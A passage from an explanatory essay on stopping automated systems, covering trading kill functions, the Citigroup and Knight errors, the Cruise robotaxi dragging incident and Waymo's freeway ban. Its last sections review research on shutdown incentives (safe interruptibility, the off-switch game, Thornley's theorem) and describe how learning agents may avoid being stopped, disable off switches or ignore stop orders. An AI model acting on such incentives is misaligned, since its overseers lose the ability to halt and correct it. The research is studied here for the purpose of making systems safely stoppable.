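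Under the regulation, compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must at all times either have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. This matters because a trader may be slow to admit a mistake, or may have caused it. Firms also need a written policy on when to use the function. Every year they must test whether their controls, including this one, can cope with twice the highest number of messages and volume of trades from the previous six months. The tests must not disturb live trading, so a firm can pass them without ever having cancelled its real orders in a crisis.

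The kill function is one of several layers of protection:

| Layer | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | An order breaches a limit on price, value or volume | That order |
| Throttle | A strategy has run a set number of times | The trading system, until a designated person switches it back on |
| Firm's kill function | Someone at the firm decides to use it | Any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders |
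| Exchange's kill function | A firm cannot cancel its own orders, the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension | Unexecuted orders from one firm |
| Trading halt | Prices move too far | Everyone's trading in one share or in the whole market |

The exchange's duty comes from a companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). The duty covers the case in which a firm's systems have failed so badly that its kill function no longer works.

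Trading halts are the least precise layer, because they respond to price moves whatever the cause and also stop people who have done nothing wrong. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stock index from the previous day's close halts trading in all stocks for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A market-wide halt would have been little use against Knight, which was pushing some stocks up and others down, so much of the effect would have cancelled out in an index. Halts in single stocks are more likely to catch such an error. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

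### What remains after the orders are gone

A kill function cancels orders that nobody has yet accepted. It cannot undo a completed trade, because the other party now owns the shares or the money.

Suppose a program should buy 1,000 shares at €50 but repeats the order 100 times. By the time someone uses the kill function, the firm has completed 60 of the purchases and 40 orders are still waiting. Cancelling the 40 saves the firm from buying another 40,000 shares. It still owns 60,000, which is 59,000 more than it wanted. Its own buying pushed up the price, so it paid €51 a share on average. If the price returns to €50 and the firm sells the excess at that price, it loses

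59,000 × (€51 − €50) = €59,000.

Selling so many shares quickly may push the price down. If the firm gets only €49 on average, it loses €118,000. It can sell slowly to avoid this, but until it finishes, it gains or loses money whenever the price moves.

Knight was in this position on a far larger scale. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In 74 others it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Holding both positions largely protected it against a general rise or fall. If every share had dropped by 1%, Knight would have lost $35 million on the shares it owned and gained $31.5 million on the short position. Yet it lost about 7% of the combined value of the two positions. Much of the loss probably arose because Knight's own trading had pushed prices up as it bought and down as it sold.

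Cancelling orders can add to a firm's risk if those orders were meant to offset a position it already held. A firm that has only stopped trading is not yet in a safe state, like a driverless car that has stopped in a busy lane. EU law therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

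### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years after Knight's failure, a typing error tested the newer controls. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes it in a *Final Notice* (2024) fining Citigroup's London trading business. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

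The trader checked one field, which normally shows the basket's value. The data feed behind it was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click.

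The hard blocks removed $248 billion. The trader then accepted a final confirmation that showed about $196 billion. Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion and began to execute the remaining $189 billion, using an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. As it did so, automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 remaining orders, worth $163 billion. By the time the trader cancelled everything, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK was down just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

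Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important hard block, a limit on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. Another control suspended sales of a share when its price moved too far. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London and restored the 5% threshold.

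The stop was slow, even though the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of the first sales at about 8:56. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave. The desk covering for it did not pass them on, and was busy telephoning colleagues to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an e-mail at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

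The Citigroup trader who had made the mistake noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, "after several attempts". The FCA does not explain why one attempt was not enough. Knight had sent its staff e-mails that went unread, and Citigroup had systems built for real-time alerts, but in both cases the warnings did not lead anyone to stop the trading.

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Citigroup, bringing the total to about £61.6 million. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), this was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. It had repeatedly warned Citigroup about the firm's trading controls since 2018. Neither regulator listed the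 delay in cancelling the orders as a separate breach.

### What supervisors have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), published in August, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many blocked orders that breached a limit before the orders left the firm's own servers. The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a poor understanding of how they worked. Other firms' simulations covered too few market conditions. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that they will make progress.

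These findings are encouraging about limits but reveal little about kill functions, which the FCA did not assess separately. The FCA also started from firms' assessments of their own compliance, though it followed up with data requests and meetings. Knight's compliance department had also assessed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule.

A flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022 prompted ESMA and national regulators to carry out a wider review in 2024. The review found that most firms used pre-trade controls, but that their practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA responded in February 2026 with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, guidance that does not bind firms or regulators.

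Much of the guidance would have helped at Knight or Citigroup. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to prevent loops like Knight's. It also recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as retyping the order details. That would have forced the Citigroup trader to look at the numbers a second time. Several soft blocks triggered together should alert the staff who monitor trading.

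### When the trading model learns

Most of these controls work whether a program's rules are handwritten or learned. A limit of €1 million per order blocks a €5 million order even if nobody can explain why the model placed it. Trading firms can therefore contain a good deal of unpredictable behaviour without interpreting the model, which makes their controls a useful example for other fields.

The limits work less well against a model that makes bad trades of a normal size. Knight's router traded more shares than customers had ordered, so it was clearly malfunctioning. When a model chooses what to buy, there is no customer order to check its trades against. ESMA notes that some firms now use reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals. Conventional algorithms then turn the signals into orders, often with no human intervention. When firms set their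 limits, ESMA wants them to consider the full range of signals a model might produce.

Learning also makes testing harder. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which they should consider doing so. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A model that learns continuously never stays the same long enough for a full test. The simplest solution is to stop the model from learning while the market is open, then retrain and test it overnight.

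Self-learning systems are also harder to restart. When a throttle disables a trading system, a designated person must switch it back on. With handwritten code, that person can wait until engineers have found and fixed the fault. An adaptive model may have kept learning during the malfunction from prices that its own orders had distorted, and staff would have to undo that learning before restarting it. The 2017 regulation has no specific rules for this because, as ESMA points out, it does not address AI. AI used for trading also falls outside the high-risk category of the EU AI Act, so the Act's general duty to provide a way of stopping high-risk systems does not apply.

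Existing law requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work, and ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable. This is a demanding standard, given that the FCA found compliance staff who did not properly understand the limits, which are much simpler than a neural network. ESMA also concludes that a firm that gets its algorithm from another company should be able to suspend or terminate the trading without that company's consent.

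American guidance has begun to cover AI agents as well. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, believes autonomous agents may need new forms of supervision, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. Both would make a kill function more reliable, because staff can cancel an agent's orders selectively only if they know which orders it placed.

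None of these rules fully deals with many firms stopping at once. If firms train similar models on the same market data, the models may fail or reach their limits within the same few minutes. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, meaning that other investors rely on them to buy and sell. If many withdrew together, prices could fall further and trigger the limits of firms still trading. Each firm must be able to shut down without disrupting the market, but no firm can test this alone, because the result depends on how many others are shutting down at the same time.

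## Robotaxis and what counts as a safe stop

A driverless car may have only a second or two to choose where to stop, whereas a trading firm that has cancelled its orders can take days to sell the shares it still owns. If the car chooses wrongly, it can injure someone. On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, then started again and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November 2026 the state imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, barring its driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets.

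### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

Cruise (2024) released two accounts of the collision in one filing. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, hired by Cruise and General Motors, wrote a report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis based mainly on the car's own recordings.

At about 9:29 p.m. the woman was crossing Fifth Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph. The Nissan carried her for nearly two seconds and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

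Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths that could lead them to collide. But it checked only whether either path would cross the car's own, and did not account for the possibility that a collision could throw her into the car's lane. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The car began to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

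The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman. Within a tenth of a second it was moving again with her underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and stopped again 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop or pull over more gently to the outermost lane. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software determined from where its sensors had last placed the object. The woman was lying so low that the relevant laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It treated a side impact as less severe, so it chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

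The car had started dragging the woman because of a misreading. It could have travelled as far as 100 feet, according to the blogger Luu's notes on the investigation. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a broken sensor.

### The minimal risk condition

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car must reach when it cannot continue. Cruise had several versions, depending on how much of the car still worked. With a minor fault, the car could finish its shift or its current trip. With a more serious one, it would pull over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. If it had lost all of that system, it would stop quickly in its own lane.

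Pulling over usually makes sense because a car stopped in traffic is a danger. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymo's cars stuck at railway crossings and stopped at intersections during a power cut. After a collision with a person, though, any further movement may be the greater danger.

Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm from driving on if so, and S the expected harm from staying in the lane. Ignoring the other risks of moving, the car should pull over only if

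pD < S.

If D is a thousand times S, the software should move the car only when the probability that nobody is under it is above 99.9%. Cruise's car had just hit something its software could not track properly, so the software had no basis for an estimate that high. A safer rule would keep the car still after it hits anything that might be a person, until a human has checked. When Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems that November, it described the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still.

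The car could stop, and did so twice, but its software had incorrect information about its surroundings, which a more powerful brake or a bigger stop button would not have fixed. Cruise apparently wrote the rules for choosing a stop by hand, although it used deep learning to predict how other road users would move. Exponent could therefore explain the choice in detail afterwards, but even a readable rule gives a bad answer if its input is wrong. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a "safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define the term. No single definition would work for a car, since staying stopped was right at Fifth and Market but would be wrong on a railway crossing.

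### Five ways to stop a robotaxi

Several people besides the car's programmers had some power to stop it, but each needed more time than the last.

| Kind of stop | Who controls it | What happened at Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own fallback | Software in the car | It chose the wrong manoeuvre within two seconds |
| Remote stop | The company's remote staff | They connected after the car had moved |
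| Stop at the scene | Police and firefighters | They arrived four to nine minutes later |
| Fleet pause | The company's managers | They refused on 3 October, but paused all driverless cars by 27 October |
| Permit suspension | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | It suspended both driverless permits on 24 October |

The California Code of Regulations already allowed a remote operator to have the ability to bring a car to a minimal risk condition. But Exponent estimates that drivers need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and this car moved off again after 1.83 seconds, so even someone watching live could probably only have shortened the dragging. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening.

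Firefighters freed the woman with heavy rescue tools. Anyone working under a driverless car needs to be sure it will not move again, and California has since strengthened its rules on this. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an April announcement, says companies must give emergency crews access to a manual override and answer their calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also send an electronic order closing an area to driverless cars. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave, and no more may enter. Some of the new rules take effect in stages.

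These powers help crews work safely after a crash and keep robotaxis away from a fire. They are far too slow for an emergency that lasts nine seconds, so the car's own fallback has to be right.

### What Cruise told the regulator

A slower stop, grounding the fleet, could still have protected other people, because every car might have responded to a similar collision the same way. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Safety and engineering staff asked that day whether to ground the fleet. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it, according to Luu.

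Cruise also met the DMV on 3 October. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) records that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of the later movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Cruise's staff insisted that they had played the whole 45-second video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had at least tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted playback. By Cruise's own account, its staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they had planned to let "the video speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that they meant to mislead the DMV. This finding calls for some caution because the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees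 and contractors but no regulators. A forensic review also could not determine which video the DMV saw.

Later that day, Cruise played the video without technical trouble to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed the second movement and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff confirmed that it had.

The DMV therefore had the authority to stop the cars from the first day, but it depended on Cruise for the evidence. In the weeks after the accident, Cruise was even talking with the DMV about expanding its San Francisco fleet. The Dutch data protection authority had been in a similar position when the tax authority denied selecting benefit applicants by nationality.

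### The suspension and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds for suspending Cruise's permits. The DMV suspended the permit for commercial service on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the permit for driverless testing on the grounds that Cruise's conduct had made the testing an unreasonable risk and that public safety required an immediate suspension.

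The suspension was only partly the "self-inflicted wound" that Quinn Emanuel called it, because the first ground was the car's behaviour and would have applied even if Cruise had been open about it. Openness might have preserved some trust, but it would also have given the DMV the evidence to act sooner.

The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but its cars had to stay off the road in the meantime, and police could impound any that operated under the suspended permit. To resume driving, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults. The DMV wanted an analysis of the accident's cause, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete data at first.

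The suspension was partial, because Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver ready to take over. This let Cruise keep collecting evidence about its software, unlike the lender in the opening example, who stopped lending and so learned nothing more. But in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. Cruise had not resumed driverless rides by then, so nobody found out whether its changes would have satisfied the DMV.

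### Waymo and the freeways

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, a Bay Area passenger wrote that a Waymo car had "blasted through cones" in a roadworks zone and sped away from the police. SFist (2026) reported the account when Waymo first suspended its freeway service. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in June because of 13 incidents in construction zones around Phoenix and the Bay Area, and kept its cars off highways until it could update their software.

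The problem recurred after the freeway service resumed. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

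The DMV imposed the freeway ban on 11 November and announced it six days later, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV may revoke a permit over an "imminent hazard" or an "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations do not define, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. Since April, the rules have also allowed narrower restrictions by location, speed, weather or fleet size.

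California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo's cars use the same software elsewhere. Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Freeways had been open to its cars in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). City service continued.

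The ban does not match the fault exactly, because most stretches of freeway have no roadworks and city streets have plenty. A ban on entering construction zones would fit the fault better, but a car cannot follow it without recognising that a road is closed. A car can easily identify a freeway from its map. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new rules, already requires companies to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the approved area and conditions. Banning freeways also makes sense because cars travel faster there, which leaves less time to correct a mistake and makes stopping in a lane more dangerous. Banning Cruise's cars from certain roads would have worked less well, because they could have hit a pedestrian on any street.

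### What Waymo must show, and what the ban costs

As of mid-November 2026, the ban was in force with no announced end date. According to Paoletto, Waymo must prove that its driverless cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before the cars can return to California's freeways. Meanwhile, Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

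Waymo's first return from a pause shows why a software update alone is weak evidence. Test mileage may not be much better. Under the new rules, a company that applies to change the operating conditions of a permit for ordinary cars must first test them for at least 25,000 miles. Suppose a car wrongly enters a construction zone once every 100,000 freeway miles on average. The chance of seeing no such error in 25,000 miles is

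e⁻⁰·²⁵ ≈ 78%.

Waymo could pass such a test without fixing anything. It would learn more by sending its cars past hundreds of real and staged closures, with different cones, signs and police signals, and counting how often the specialist had to intervene.

Stopping a service can also lead to more injuries if its cars are safer than the drivers who replace them. According to Waymo's own safety data, its cars had injury crashes at a rate about 80% below that of comparable human drivers. If California had suspended the whole service and every passenger had switched to a car with a human driver, injury crashes on those journeys would have risen about fivefold by Waymo's figures. In practice, some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, so the increase would have been smaller.

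These figures are a good argument for keeping the city service but a much weaker one for keeping the freeway service. Waymo began offering public freeway rides only in November 2025, and only in some of its cities, so most of the driving behind the figures probably took place on other roads. The count of injury crashes also leaves out a car that drives through a construction site without hitting anyone, however close it came to the workers. Cruise's record had looked good too. The woman at Fifth and Market was the first pedestrian injured in a collision with one of its driverless cars in more than five million miles.

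## How being stopped affects what a system learns

A system that keeps learning while people stop it can change its behavior, because the stops become part of the experience it learns from. California's freeway ban, by contrast, did not by itself change how Waymo's software drives. A system that learns from stops may start to avoid whatever tends to get it stopped, even if that is the most useful part of its job, and a capable enough system might learn to disable its off switch. Researchers have studied this problem since at least 2015, mostly with mathematics and small simulated worlds. Some try to make a system indifferent to being stopped, and others try to give it a reason to accept it.

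Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning. The learning program, called an agent, is always in some state, such as standing at a warehouse door. It takes an action, such as going out, receives a reward, and arrives in a new state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. A simple agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state, and corrects the table after each step. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by picking one at random.

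### The robot that learned to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, which the designers set higher because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these shutdowns as part of the job, going out earns only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay in. Cursor's Composer drifted similarly when it began asking questions instead of editing code.

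Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the records is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If an operator halts a robot whenever it is about to slip on a steep ramp, deleting those trips leaves only the ones where the ramp was safe, and the robot will rate the ramp too highly.

They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. While interrupted, the agent must follow a substitute policy, such as standing still, and the records look as if it had chosen to do so. If π(a) is the probability that the agent would normally take action a, and h(a) is the probability under the substitute policy, the agent takes the action with probability

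θI · h(a) + (1 − θI) · π(a).

Here I, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the situation calls for a halt, and θ is an upper limit on the probability that a halt takes effect. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. More precisely, as θ rises towards 1, the agent's policy must become as good as the best policy for a world where nobody interrupts it again.

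### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic methods, both move the estimate for the last action towards a target, which is the reward r plus the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the next action actually taken)

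Consider one trip at a time, without discounting. Going out earns nothing by itself. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Half the time the robot's next action is to carry a box, and half the time the operator forces it to stand still, so Sarsa's estimate for going out settles at

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

This is less than 0.6, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, whether or not the operator let the robot take it, so its estimate settles at 1 and the robot keeps going out.

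Orseau and Armstrong prove that this holds generally, under conditions discussed below. Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, but it becomes so with a small change, which is to update after an interruption using an action drawn from the agent's normal policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

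The result for Q-learning depends on how the designers record the halt. If they record the robot as carrying a box and earning nothing on rainy days, carrying appears to be worth only 0.5, and Q-learning will keep the robot indoors too. The safely interruptible robot also earns less while the rain lasts, averaging 0.5 outdoors when it could earn 0.6 by sorting boxes. The designers accept this loss so that the robot does not plan its work around the switch.

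### A stop button that sometimes has to fail

An agent can learn the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every state, and interruptions can prevent this. If an operator always halts a robot at the edge of a cliff, the robot never learns what its other actions there would lead to. The proof therefore requires that halts sometimes fail, though less and less often, and that exploration fades slowly. In one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state and obeys a halt with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. The chance of an exploratory move that nobody interrupts is then at least cc′/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries every action infinitely often.

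If c′ is 1, one halt in ten fails on the hundredth visit to a state. If c′ is 0.01, one in a thousand fails, but the agent learns more slowly. Even the lower failure rate would be hard to accept in a car or a hospital, so engineers would have to do this part of the training in simulation or give up the guarantee.

The proof for Q-learning and Sarsa also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover environments where accidents can be irreversible. It guarantees only long-run behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible. They mention policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values and includes the usual methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. A planned halt, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, may need a different solution,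 because the agent should prepare by finishing or securing its work.

The problem is harder when several agents learn together. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017) found conditions that are sufficient for safe interruptibility when each agent learns about the group's joint actions, but not when each learns independently. Suppose an operator halts one robot in a doorway and a second robot gets stuck behind it. The second robot may learn to avoid the door even though nobody interrupted it. If the agents can detect interruptions, removing the affected observations solves the problem even for independent learners.

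The largest limitation of Orseau and Armstrong's approach is that it assumes the designers have already chosen the right reward. Their robot learns nothing from being stopped. This is sensible when the operator stops it because of rain, but it also means the robot learns nothing when the operator stops it from hitting a colleague. The fault in OpenAI's 2025 update was in the reward itself, so safe interruptibility would not have corrected it.

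### The off-switch game

A different approach treats the human's decision to stop a system as useful information. It starts from a worry that the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Having a task that it cannot finish while switched off is enough to make a robot resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human. The robot can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

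Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

An infallible human would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

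0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

| Robot's choice | Value with an infallible human | Value with a human who errs with probability e |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 8 | 8 − 12e |

Waiting beats acting at once only when e is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

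People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper's model of an imperfect human reflects this. With one setting, the human wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12%. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

A robot has a reason to accept a stop if it is unsure what people want and their decisions are a good guide to it. A confident robot has much less reason to. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 20%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 2%. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

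Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not work, because it would have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch game

In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

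The robot may also know things that the human does not. Suppose it has seen that a bridge is safe, while the human has only an old report that it is not. The human may have good reasons to order a stop, but the robot can still expect a better result from ignoring the order. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such private information and finds that it changes the robot's incentives in unintuitive ways, even under ideal assumptions. This is a serious problem for the systems people most want to be able to stop, since those systems often process far more data than their supervisors can.

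Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend the general approach but accept that differing beliefs about the world undermine its guarantees. They also prove that if humans make mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty about their preferences, deferring is never the best choice. Standard neural networks make a failure to defer more likely because they give single predictions with no measure of uncertainty. The usual training data for language models also contribute, because people must choose the better of two answers even when they cannot compare them. They may then choose differently on different days, and the robot will interpret this as unreliable judgement.

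The game assumes that the robot's goal is already to do what is best for the human, and that it lacks only the details. In practice, this may be the hardest condition to meet. A system that has learned a different goal, as the health-care tool did when it predicted spending instead of need, gains nothing from the human's opinion about what people want.

### Why a useful agent may care about its switch

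The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. Benavoli and colleagues summarise two of his results about agents' preferences, a term that here describes only how an agent chooses and implies no feelings. First, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. Second, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

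Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if someone presses its stop button, and the chance of a press is 50%. If it leaves the button alone, its expected reward is 6. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expected reward rises to 9.2, so it would give up as much as 3.2 in reward to do so. If being shut down brought a higher reward than continuing, the agent would press the button itself.

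*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the six assumptions behind the first result. The agent's preferences do not depend on which other options are available. They are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It favours a higher chance of a better outcome. It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. Finally, it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

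Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it shows how a system would respond to an actual request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something foul from the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful. An agent that respects people's wishes also would not be indifferent to defying them, and this violates the sixth assumption.

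This is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction about every AI system. But both parts of the reply apply only to an agent that already gives weight to what people want, and the first part repeats the off-switch game's argument. Thornley's result still applies to an agent that gives human wishes too little weight or none. Thorstad would reply that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that future systems will be that indifferent.

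### Training an agent not to compare short runs with long ones

Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between some outcomes. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a short run with four coins to a short run with three. It has no preference between a short run with four coins and a long run with ten, even if the long run's total rises to eleven. An agent that was indifferent between the four and the ten would choose the long run once it offered eleven. Because shutdown makes a run shorter, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths has no reason to use resources to prevent it.

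To train this, the team lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, which pushes it to vary them at random. The researchers then measure two things. Neutrality is

−Σ p(l) · log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the agent ends up with a run of length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

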